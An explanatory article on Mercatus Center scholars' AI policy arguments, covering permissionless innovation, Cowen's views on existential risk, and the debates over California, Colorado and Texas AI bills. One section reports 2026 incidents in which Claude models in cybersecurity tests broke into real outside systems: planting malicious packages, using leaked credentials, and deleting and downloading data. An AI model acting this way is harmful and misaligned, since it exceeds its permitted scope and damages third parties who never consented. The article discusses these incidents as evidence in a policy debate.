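# The Mercatus Center's AI policy scholars and permissionless innovation

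## What is the Mercatus Center, and what does permissionless innovation mean?

The Mercatus Center is a free-market research center on the Arlington, Virginia, campus of George Mason University. Its staff of more than 200 works on regulation, government spending, monetary policy and technology, and tries to bring the results to legislators and officials. In technology policy, its scholars have mostly defended permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free by default to experiment with new technology without prior approval. Several have since applied that idea to artificial intelligence, and some have changed it in doing so.

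Richard Fink founded the center in 1980 at Rutgers University in New Jersey, as the Center for the Study of Market Processes. It moved to George Mason University in the mid-1980s and took its present name, from the Latin word for market, in 1999. Mercatus is based at the university and has academic ties to it, but it is a separate nonprofit with its own employees and receives no money from the university. Its revenue was $48.3 million in 2025. Benjamin Klutsey directs the center. Tyler Cowen, a George Mason economist, was formerly its general director and now chairs the board.

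The industrialist Charles Koch and his family have been major donors since the mid-1980s, and Koch is an emeritus member of the board. By 2010 the family had also given George Mason more than $30 million. Critics have focused on this money and what it buys. In Jane Mayer's 2010 *New Yorker* article about the Koch brothers, the Democratic strategist Rob Stein called Mercatus "ground zero for deregulation policy in Washington." The description has some basis. When the White House budget office asked the public in 2001 which federal rules to revise or scrap, Mercatus submitted 44 of the 71 proposals. In a 2018 headline, *The Intercept* accused the center of pretending not to be part of the university. Mercatus has described itself as "university-based" when introducing its work.

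Mercatus defends its independence by pointing out that it takes no support from George Mason or from federal, state or local government. Its papers also carry a notice that they are not official positions of the center. Neither point fully answers the complaint, which is about private donors. A donor doesn't need to dictate conclusions if the center hires people who already hold them. That is a reason to check the scholars' arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

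Besides Cowen, four scholars have written much of the center's work on AI. Adam Thierer was a senior research fellow from 2010 to 2022, according to the Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* page, and then went to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow in the center's AI and Progress program, later moved to the libertarian Cato Institute, according to Cato's *Matt Mittelsteadt* page. Ryan Hauser joined Mercatus in 2025.

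Dean Ball has changed jobs the most. He left his Mercatus research fellowship in 2025 for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the "primary staff drafter" of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose two top executives, Graves and Bodach (2026), credit him a little more loosely with "co-authorship" of the plan in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. In June 2026, Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI on July 6 to lead a new team on policy for the most advanced AI, while keeping a nonresident post at the foundation. By August he had opened the team's blog on OpenAI's site with a post called *Introducing Intelligence Age*. His Mercatus work therefore predates his job at an AI company.

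### Thierer's argument

The fullest statement of permissionless innovation is Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the revised edition of a 2014 book. Thierer starts with what he calls the "permission question", which is whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and release it. People who answer yes hold the precautionary principle, the view that the law should restrict a new technology until its developers show that it is safe. Under permissionless innovation, experiments go ahead by default unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm to society, and the law deals with other problems if and when they appear.

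In a remark that a Mercatus colleague quotes in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that under a strict precautionary principle, "planes, trains, and automobiles should have all been pre-emptively banned." All of them were dangerous at first. Nobody could have shown that an early airplane was safe, because people learned to make airplanes safe by flying, crashing and redesigning them. Requiring proof of safety first prevents the trial and error that would produce it. The example works only against the strict form of the principle, though. A milder rule could have let the Wright brothers fly while keeping paying passengers on the ground for a few years.

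Thierer's case for the permissive default has four parts. He argues first that neither regulators nor inventors can foresee what people will do with a new tool. His main example is the early Internet. The United States prohibited commercial use of the network until the early 1990s. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending electronic mail over ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner, for commercial profit or political purposes was antisocial and illegal. The people behind the rule probably could not imagine online shops, search engines or social networks, so they had no idea what it was preventing, and Thierer does not accuse them of bad motives.

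Thierer finds the same mistake in a 2013 speech by Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Ramirez told companies not to collect or keep personal data without an identified purpose. He replies that translation tools, spam filters, traffic maps and spell-checkers came about partly because someone found a new use for existing data. A company that has to name its purpose at the start can never make that kind of discovery, or at least has to ask the federal government for permission each time.

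The most important part of the argument is about harms that nobody sees. Thierer borrows it from Frédéric Bastiat, the 19th-century French economist who told his readers to look past a policy's visible effects to its invisible ones. If a regulator lets through a product that injures people, there are victims, news stories and perhaps a hearing, but if the regulator blocks a product that would have helped people, the harm goes unnoticed. Rules that officials build around worst cases will therefore look less harmful than they are. Thierer also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticized "trial without error," the demand to know how an experiment will turn out before anyone may run it. When trials become more expensive, people run fewer of them, and the hazards that a new technology might have reduced continue to do damage.

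The argument is good but hard to test, because the lost benefits never occurred and so can't be recorded. Thierer offers two kinds of evidence, one of which is testimony from investors. Tim Chang, a venture capitalist at the Mayfield Fund, said that he would "scream in fear and run away" from a business plan that required approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and he had never backed such a company. Chang's testimony shows that the approval process deters investment, but not whether the products that never came to market would have done more good than the FDA did by keeping bad ones out.

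The other evidence is a comparison of the United States with Europe. The European Union adopted restrictive rules on data collection in 1995. The United States decided in the mid-1990s to open the Internet to commerce, and the Clinton administration declared in a 1997 policy framework that the private sector should lead. Two decades later, in a survey that Thierer cites, 11 of the world's 15 most valuable Internet companies were American and none was European. It is unclear how much of this large gap comes from regulation. Thierer himself puts weight on the stigma that Europeans attach to business failure, which is more cultural than legal, and he does not try to separate its effect from that of regulation.

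Thierer's case for a permissive default also depends on people's ability to adapt to disruptive inventions. He thinks the public usually resists a new technology, then adjusts, then cannot imagine life without it. When cheap cameras spread in the late 1800s, the *New York Times* complained of "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for regulation of public photography in a famous *Harvard Law Review* essay on the right to privacy. Instead, Thierer writes, attitudes changed quickly and people worked out an etiquette for where one may take a picture. He tells similar stories about the telephone, caller ID and Gmail. Gmail alarmed privacy advocates in 2004 because Google matched advertisements to the words in people's messages, but it had 425 million active users by 2012.

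Manners and law both helped people adjust to the camera. Courts and legislatures took up Warren and Brandeis's idea, and one of the legal claims that grew out of it, for intrusion upon a person's seclusion, appears later in the book among Thierer's own remedies. All eight technologies in this part of the book are ones whose early critics, on his telling, exaggerated. A list that included asbestos or leaded gasoline would give a different impression of how well people muddle through. Thierer's examples show that early alarm by itself is weak evidence, but they can't show how often it turns out to be right.

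### After-the-fact enforcement

The last part of Thierer's argument is after-the-fact enforcement, which means applying the law once harm or illegal conduct has occurred instead of requiring approval beforehand. He takes this principle from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote about communications in 1983 that "enforcement must be after the fact, not by prior restraint," and extends it to technology in general.

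Thierer argues that much of the law this requires already exists. The main instrument is tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them. A company needs no license to sell a new and possibly dangerous product, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer before anyone sues. Contract law holds companies to their promises. Trespass law and "Peeping Tom" statutes can deal with someone who flies a camera drone past a neighbor's window. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Its test for unfairness suits Thierer's approach because it excludes speculative harm and requires a substantial injury that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided.

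Where existing law falls short, he would turn to restrictive regulation only after trying measures such as public education, industry codes of conduct and rules that make companies disclose what they do. He objects to officials imposing precaution on everyone, but not to a family or company choosing it for itself.

Thierer gives much of the credit for the Internet's growth to Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and he says the modern Internet probably would not exist without it. The companies in his leading success story were therefore free from much liability as well as from prior approval. He answers that the law should hold the user who did the wrong responsible, not the platform. That position is coherent, but it means the Internet boom was not a clean test of the system he recommends, in which firms innovate freely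 and then pay for the damage they cause.

### The exceptions

Thierer says the question he heard most often about the first edition was when precaution makes sense, and he added a section to the second edition to answer it. He writes that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position," and he does not object to government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas. He accepts at least a light version of the precautionary principle where a new technology threatens harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic," and he suggests a narrower name for it, the "anti-catastrophe principle."

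He also lists criteria for precaution, which he says might make sense when harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. It generally does not when the alleged harm is improbable, psychological, distant, without a clear timeline, trivial or reversible. To decide which description fits, Thierer turns to benefit-cost analysis, in which officials define the problem, compare several responses, including doing nothing, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. Those who want a restriction still bear the burden of proof. The analysis must also cover the restriction's own dangers, since a measure against one risk can create another.

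Thierer finds the case for prudence easier to make for genetic experimentation and human cloning, because these technologies could alter human nature and the relationship between generations. He does not propose specific rules for them, and he insists that most debates over innovation involve nothing so serious.

The position therefore allows courts, consumer protection, disclosure rules, and even advance controls on the most dangerous things, but it rejects advance control as the normal response to uncertainty. Cases are difficult when a harm meets some of the criteria for advance controls but not others. Thierer gives no guidance for a harm that would be catastrophic and irreversible but is also distant and of unknown probability. In 2016 he did not think AI raised this difficulty. He listed AI among the advances that the coming technological revolution would bring, and he mentioned "killer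 robots destroying humanity" only as an example of the dystopian stories that critics of technology like to tell.

The Mercatus Center now uses the idea to describe its technology research as a whole, though it may disclaim official positions in individual papers. On its current *Technology and Innovation* page, the center complains that a precautionary approach among policymakers has produced a "labyrinth of permits and red tape." It says its research makes the case for a "permissionless approach," on the ground that "experimentation with new technologies and innovations should generally be permitted by default," which is Thierer's definition with a word or two changed. The older titles on the page apply the approach to drones, taxis, 3-D printing and supersonic aircraft, while the newer ones are mostly about AI.

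## Why do these scholars want AI to spread quickly?

Thierer's argument is mostly about what government should not do. The Mercatus scholars who turned to AI after him kept that argument and added the goal of diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use by firms, households and governments. American firms and researchers produced 61 cutting-edge AI models in 2023, compared with 15 from Chinese organizations, but Ball (2024) warned in *Building America's Applied AI Workforce* that innovations "matter little if they are not utilized."

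A month later, *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a brief written in collaboration with Ball, turned this goal into a program for the federal government. It opens with the history of electricity. When Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, it burned for a few days at most, while a gas lamp lasted for months. Nobody had yet discovered the electron, and almost no one had electric power. By 1930 most American factories, offices and homes had electricity. Mittelsteadt thinks AI may change society even more, and he doubts that legislators can predict which of its problems will matter most.

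### What Mittelsteadt wants from government

His brief offers four principles for coping with that uncertainty. He wants an agile state, meaning agencies with enough money, staff and equipment to respond to whatever happens, and fewer internal rules to slow them down. He also wants agencies to avoid committing too much to any one risk without ample evidence. Officials should look for engineering solutions before they write new rules, and should adopt a rule only after checking that the agency has the technical tools to enforce it.

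The other two principles are diffusion and conduct regulation. Conduct regulation means rules on what people do with AI, such as fraud, as opposed to rules on AI models themselves. Mittelsteadt's reason for preferring it is that technology changes much faster than people's views about what should be illegal. Fraud, theft and murder have been crimes for centuries, whereas a law written around today's models may soon be out of date. (Ball, his collaborator, later came to doubt that conduct regulation was enough for the most advanced systems.)

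Mittelsteadt then lists eleven options for Congress and the executive branch, most of which would give the government more work. One is a map of the rules that already apply to AI. Agencies would first review their own statutes and announce how they apply to AI, as the Federal Communications Commission did when it confirmed that robocall law covers AI-generated voices. The White House budget office or another agency would then match each agency's powers to the likely uses of AI. Congress would get a report on the gaps, overlaps and contradictions, and companies would get a public tool for looking up who regulates what.

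The federal government had already tried part of this in 2020, when President Trump ordered agencies to identify their powers over AI, but only 12% complied. Mittelsteadt blames this on Trump signing the order weeks before leaving office and on no one being responsible for carrying it out. He would put the budget office or a similar agency in charge, with legislation as a fallback.

Mittelsteadt also wants agencies to tell Congress where an old statute does not fit AI, and his model is the Food and Drug Administration. By the fall of 2024, the FDA had approved more than 900 medical devices that include AI and had proposed a more flexible process for software that keeps changing after approval. Thierer used the FDA as his example of how prior approval scares off investors, while Mittelsteadt takes its approval process as given and wants it to work better.

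Other options would fund forensic tools, such as software that identifies AI-generated evidence in court, and surveys of how widely Americans use AI. Little of this resembles the deregulation Mercatus is known for. A government that leaves people free to experiment and deals with harm afterwards needs to be good at noticing and responding to harm. Mittelsteadt is more open about the cost of that than Thierer was.

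Mittelsteadt would also spend more on the National Vulnerability Database, a federal catalog of software flaws that engineers use to find weaknesses in their systems. By 2024, it had too few staff to keep up with new flaws, so he asked for enough people and money to log them without delay.

He expected AI to help attackers with deceptive emails, malware and reconnaissance, and did not mention AI systems that find flaws in bulk. But his proposal does not depend on that forecast, because he asked for "threat-agnostic" capacity, which is useful against any threat. Hiring has limits, because a staff large enough for the 2024 backlog would soon fall behind again if AI doubled the number of flaws reported each year. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, so the hard part would be working out quickly which ones are urgent.

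### Does society learn the dangers through use?

Mittelsteadt argues that diffusion makes people both more prosperous and safer. The iPhone was a marvel in 2007, he writes, but it did not change society until millions of developers could experiment with it. Wide use is also how a society discovers what is wrong with a technology, and policymakers "can't acquire that knowledge without allowing extensive practical use." He therefore opposes making developers certify that a model is free of risk before they release it, because laboratory tests are too limited for anyone to do that honestly and the requirement would discourage the experiments that reveal the risks.

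Accidents at several AI companies in 2026 bear on this claim. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI revealed that several of its models had reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later gave a fuller account and added a fourth incident.

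In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 planted a harmful program on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

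Some of this supports Mittelsteadt, because a certificate based on Anthropic's pre-release audits would have offered little assurance. Anthropic admits that those audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both lacked a solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

But the danger was discovered in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, not through diffusion, and Anthropic never intended to release the research model. Anthropic also thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where customers don't ask for a cyberattack and the released models have additional safeguards. If so, millions of people could have used Claude for years without discovering the problem. The organizations harmed were not customers trying out a product, and they had no say in the experiment.

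Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could study the behavior in the laboratory. It ran each model 150 times through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates probably overstate the problem, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the situation was fake. Even so, Anthropic learned something from testing that it had not learned from its customers. Mittelsteadt's own eleventh option, which would let the government's AI Safety Institute study particular threats in depth, assumes that this kind of learning is possible.

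The fourth incident is a problem for after-the-fact enforcement. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find out until August. A court can't compensate victims for a break-in that nobody has noticed. Accidents can also take time to interpret. In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

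Mittelsteadt is right that laboratory testing cannot prove a model safe. His stronger claim, that policymakers can learn the dangers only from extensive practical use, does not fit these cases. Anthropic has drawn nearly the opposite lesson, and now cites the difficulty of predicting a model's behavior as one reason to pace the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can keep up.

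### Cowen on growth and existential risk

Tyler Cowen's case for speed begins with economic growth. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that growth matters so much because it compounds, and that people alive today should not heavily discount the welfare of future generations. He wants societies to aim for the highest sustainable rate of growth, within limits set by human rights.

Small differences in growth rates become large differences in the size of an economy over time. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.69 times its original size after 50 years, while one that grows by 2.5% is 3.44 times, or about 28% larger than the first. The slower economy would need another 12 years to reach that size. If faster adoption of AI added half a percentage point to growth, delaying it would mean losing a lot of income, and most of the loss would fall on people who are too young to vote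 or not yet born.

The word "sustainable" matters because an economy that collapses stops compounding. In the example, an additional 22% chance of losing everything would cancel the expected gain in output in year 50. Anyone who counted the deaths as well as the lost output would accept only a much smaller risk. The growth argument alone can't settle how fast AI should spread, because that also depends on how much danger the extra speed adds.

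Cowen took up that danger in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. He writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history," with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. He says AI will bring such change, and that American dominance is also under strain. He compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and helped bring on Europe's wars of religion. Nobody at the time foresaw these effects, he argues, yet most people would still choose a world with printing.

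Cowen concludes that the right attitude to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism." He considers every specific long-term scenario unlikely, including human extinction. He also distrusts long chains of argument about the subject, because destruction is much easier to imagine than the complicated ways a society adapts, and people become gloomier the longer they speculate. He still supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it.

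The blogger Scott Alexander made the main objection in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People could list dozens of things the aliens might want, including trade, religious converts and killing everyone. Being one item on a long list would not make killing everyone only 1% likely, since the items are not equally likely and anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more.

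Alexander doesn't think history settles the question either. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and he says Cowen hasn't given one. Alexander estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction and asks for Cowen's estimate.

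Alexander is right that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think a danger is small. But his own rule for total uncertainty, assigning a probability of 50%, has a similar weakness to the list of scenarios, because the result depends on which statement one asks about. In *0. Introduction*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum defends Cowen's agnosticism as a real disagreement about method, arguing that people may overestimate their ability to forecast complex social change. That warning is fair, but it applies to optimists too, including Cowen, who forecasts that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh the bad."

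Alexander quotes Cowen's essay at length but skips the part that best answers him. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the stable period is ending with or without AI. If people refused AI, they would still face the upheaval but miss the benefits, which he thinks include help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, so a pause might only give China the lead.

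This argument is better than the one Alexander attacks and does not depend on everything being fine, but it is incomplete. The end of stability does not make every speed equally dangerous, and a country that can't stop a technology may still be able to slow the riskiest parts of it. Cowen replied to Alexander, who answered in turn. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that some of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood the original essay.

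In April 2023, Cowen put the burden of proof on those who thought AI was dangerous. On Marginal Revolution, he asked for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AI as capable as humans is high. He had already asked GPT-4 and several people who ought to know, and none had produced one. If the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, he wrote, someone should be able to model how it would happen. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that researchers had neglected formal papers and could name only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to show that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, which would justify investigating it whether its probability was 10% or 90%.

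Cowen added that the missing paper did not make the claims of extreme risk wrong. Asking for such a paper is reasonable, though he had not offered a model of his own showing that the risk is low. In *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 EconTalk interview with the economist Russ Roberts, he also argued that the people most worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

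Much of this dispute is about building more powerful AI, while Mittelsteadt and Ball were mainly writing about the use of existing AI. A hospital that adopts a current model to read X-rays adds little to the danger Alexander fears, but training a far more capable model may add a lot, even if nobody outside its developer uses it. Use and development are connected because money from customers pays for the next model, but someone could accept most of Mittelsteadt's brief and still want the leading developers to slow down.

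### Hauser and the center's position in 2026

Ryan Hauser shares Cowen's distrust of apocalyptic argument, but for a different reason. In the essay that introduces his newsletter and podcast, *Machine Culture*, Hauser compares talk of superintelligence to theology about the end of the world. When people promise infinite bliss or infinite loss, he argues, nobody can weigh costs against benefits, and practical, local governance starts to seem irrelevant or even dangerous. He would rather see talented people work on specific problems than try to remake society. He agrees with Mittelsteadt and Brent Skorup, who argued earlier that AI is many technologies and that different uses need different policies.

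Hauser's complaint is a good objection to arguments that depend on infinite stakes, but it doesn't apply to Alexander's, which needs only an ordinary probability of a very bad outcome. Hauser himself expects AI to create "fat-tail threats and opportunities," meaning extreme events that are more likely than people tend to assume, and he says it is dangerous to ignore them. He also admits that his moral and metaphysical commitments bias him against claims that AI will bring about a utopia.

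*What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026), a January newsletter by Ben Brophy, the Mercatus Center's vice president for strategic engagement, sets out the center's plans for the year. Brophy wrote that Mercatus builds on the work of scholars such as Hauser to argue for "post-hoc accountability over prior restraint," which means after-the-fact enforcement. He warned against regulation based on models and against "premature licensing regimes." The word "premature" leaves room for licensing later, though Brophy did not say what would justify it. He also promised attention to AI's effects on labor markets, the structure of firms and the capacity of the state, which are close to Mittelsteadt's concerns in 2024.

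That spring, Mercatus scholar Satya Marar used Thierer's phrase in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar 2026), praising the Trump administration's new framework for AI legislation because it largely takes a "permissionless innovation" approach and targets concrete harms. He also wanted the framework to do more to help AI spread. He endorsed his colleague Revana Sharfuddin's proposal to let employers deduct the full cost of training workers to use AI, and he would extend the same treatment to a broader range of infrastructure that AI depends on, including utility poles for rural broadband. He supported the administration's plan to displace many state AI rules, which he thought would otherwise impose mounting costs on any company that operates nationwide.

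## What did they argue about state AI bills?

The dispute over state AI rules began in California two years before Marar backed displacing them in 2026. Dean Ball did most of the arguing, first from outside Mercatus and then as one of its research fellows.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to keep the most powerful AI models from causing a catastrophe. The final text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million to train. The first figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model.

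Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the bill also prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained and required an annual outside audit from 2026.

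Ball attacked the bill in its first week in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was then at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The version he read was much stricter than the final one. Before training began, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. Ball thought the conditions for developers who couldn't do so would rule out releasing their models openly. He called this the precautionary principle, and it fits Thierer's definition because developers had to prove safety before the model existed.

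Ball argued that no developer could honestly give such a guarantee. Posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, he had GPT-4 write an email asking employees to reset their passwords. A hacker could use the same email to steal those passwords. GPT-4 couldn't verify his identity, and its developer can't inspect the defenses of every plant in the country. He added that Apple can't promise that nobody will commit a crime with a MacBook.

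The example is weaker than it looks, because the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, and hackers wrote such emails long before GPT-4. Ball, who had warned readers that he was not a lawyer, also wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

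In April, Cowen published more of Ball's criticism in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball mocked the bill's references to models that commit crimes on their own or "escape" from data centers as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law." Wiener later told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the danger was "not science fiction at all." Wiener was answering a different point, since he was talking about criminals with AI tools and Ball about AI acting alone. But Ball's example looks weaker now, because the Claude models that broke into outside companies in 2026 had not been asked to attack a real target, though the damage was far below the bill's threshold.

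By June, Ball was a research fellow at Mercatus. In August, Wiener amended the bill heavily. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They required developers to publish their safety plans and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," the usual standard in tort law. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, which brought the bill closer to after-the-fact enforcement. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a defense of the bill published by Brookings, argued that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 mostly clarified what that meant.

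Ball gave Wiener credit for the late changes but still opposed the bill. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded days after the veto, he said that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a fast-changing technology, or how much help counted as "materially enabling" a harm. He also worried about open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and alter such a model, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. Ball could not see how the much more capable open models he expected in three or four years could comply.

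The sponsors had made some allowance for this. The duty to be able to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's control, and someone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no duties. According to Calvin, the original developer would be responsible only if its model had really helped the attacker. The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous future open models will be. The bill was meant to stop the release of any model that would help a stranger kill thousands of people, but if no open model would do that, the bill put a useful kind of software at risk for no benefit.

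Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of where people use them. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He still held that there was a problem to solve and that it was not only Washington's responsibility. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations." Ball, who had opposed the bill, found Newsom's message confusing and contradictory. He feared that it pointed toward separate rules for every use of AI, which he liked even less than SB 1047.

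### The trouble with compute thresholds

Ball did think Newsom had a point about thresholds, and his example was o1, a pair of OpenAI models released earlier that month. Until then, the main way to improve a language model was to train a bigger one on more data. That takes more computation, so training computation was a fair guide to a model's capability. For o1, OpenAI trained a model of roughly GPT-4's size further, to reason through a problem before answering. Much of the improvement came from this later training, and the model did better still when it had more time to think, sometimes a couple of minutes. A threshold based on training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses while it answers. Ball said the o1 models appeared to fall below the bill's threshold, yet had the best benchmark scores on the market.

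The first draft of SB 1047 covered any model that performed as well as the big ones. Ball objected in February that small models soon catch up with large ones, so the law would then cover startups. The final bill dropped that clause and so could miss a cheap model as capable as any it covered. Ball's two complaints are consistent, and together they make a good case that no simple definition of a dangerous model will work for long.

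They don't show that a threshold is useless, however. The sponsors wanted one mainly to exempt small companies. Crossing it would have required a developer to test the model, without implying that the state had found it dangerous. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure. California's 2025 law, SB 53, later closed part of the gap by counting additional training toward the same 10^26 operations. Ball came to prefer entity-based regulation, in which the law targets companies instead of models.

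He also thought some of SB 1047 was worth saving, preferably in a federal law, including the published safety plans and whistleblower protection at the leading companies. He was open to audits of the plans as well. He reasoned that the fight over the bill had really been about what future models will be able to do, that employees of OpenAI or Anthropic knew much more about this than he did, and that disclosure would narrow the gap.

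### Colorado, Texas and paperwork in advance

Colorado had already passed a different kind of law, SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed with misgivings in May 2024. It covered AI of any size that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision" about such things as a person's job, schooling, loan or insurance. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination by software based on race, sex, age or similar traits. Businesses that used such AI had to manage the risk of discrimination and write an impact assessment every year.

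In fall 2024, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, circulated a similar draft in Texas. Ball reviewed it in Hyperdimensional's *California, Hold My Beer* and found that it would have banned any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent. Every language model can do that, so the draft unintentionally came close to banning them all.

The version that Capriglione formally introduced, HB 1709, was narrower, but Ball still called it the most aggressive AI bill with a serious chance of passing. In Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, he described how an employer hiring one person might use software to write the job description, place advertisements, block bots, filter applicants, schedule interviews, read resumes and set the salary. He counted seven systems, each needing an impact assessment that the employer would have to rewrite every year and whenever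 a developer substantially changed the system. He put the possible fines for neglecting these assessments at $350,000 to $1.4 million. Each violation carried a fine of $50,000 to $100,000, so the upper figure requires two violations per system at the maximum fine.

Some of these examples are doubtful. HB 1709 defined a substantial factor as one that carried more weight than any other in the decision, and software that schedules an interview seldom decides who gets the job. Software that discards most applications is a much clearer case. But an employer would have to work out which software counted, with heavy fines for a wrong answer, and many would write the reports to be safe.

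Ball mainly objected that complying with such laws would cost more than their modest benefits were worth. He also complained that businesses could not tell when the laws applied. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) pointed to Colorado, where an official task force had spent months trying to improve SB 205. It reported "firm disagreement" over the meaning of "substantial factor" and had not settled what care a company owed. He argued that discrimination was already illegal, so the only new element was the attempt to prevent it in advance.

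Ball took his cost figure from a European think tank, which estimated that the EU's AI Act could raise a company's spending on AI by as much as 17%. The state bills resembled the Act and in places copied it, but the figure is a rough guide at best, since it concerns another law and dates from before ChatGPT. Ball weighed this cost against the small number of proven harms, such as the eight false arrests that *The Washington Post* had traced to facial recognition.

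One of Ball's examples is a program hospitals used that recommended less care for Black patients, because it had learned from records of past spending and less money had been spent on their care. Ball treats this as a badly designed product that existing law can deal with. But the example weakens his argument, because a patient who gets less care can't see how the software scored anyone else and so has no reason to sue. Requiring an assessment before the software is used is one way to make a hospital check for unequal treatment, but the assessment would have to compare outcomes between groups, not just state the software's purpose and foreseeable risks.

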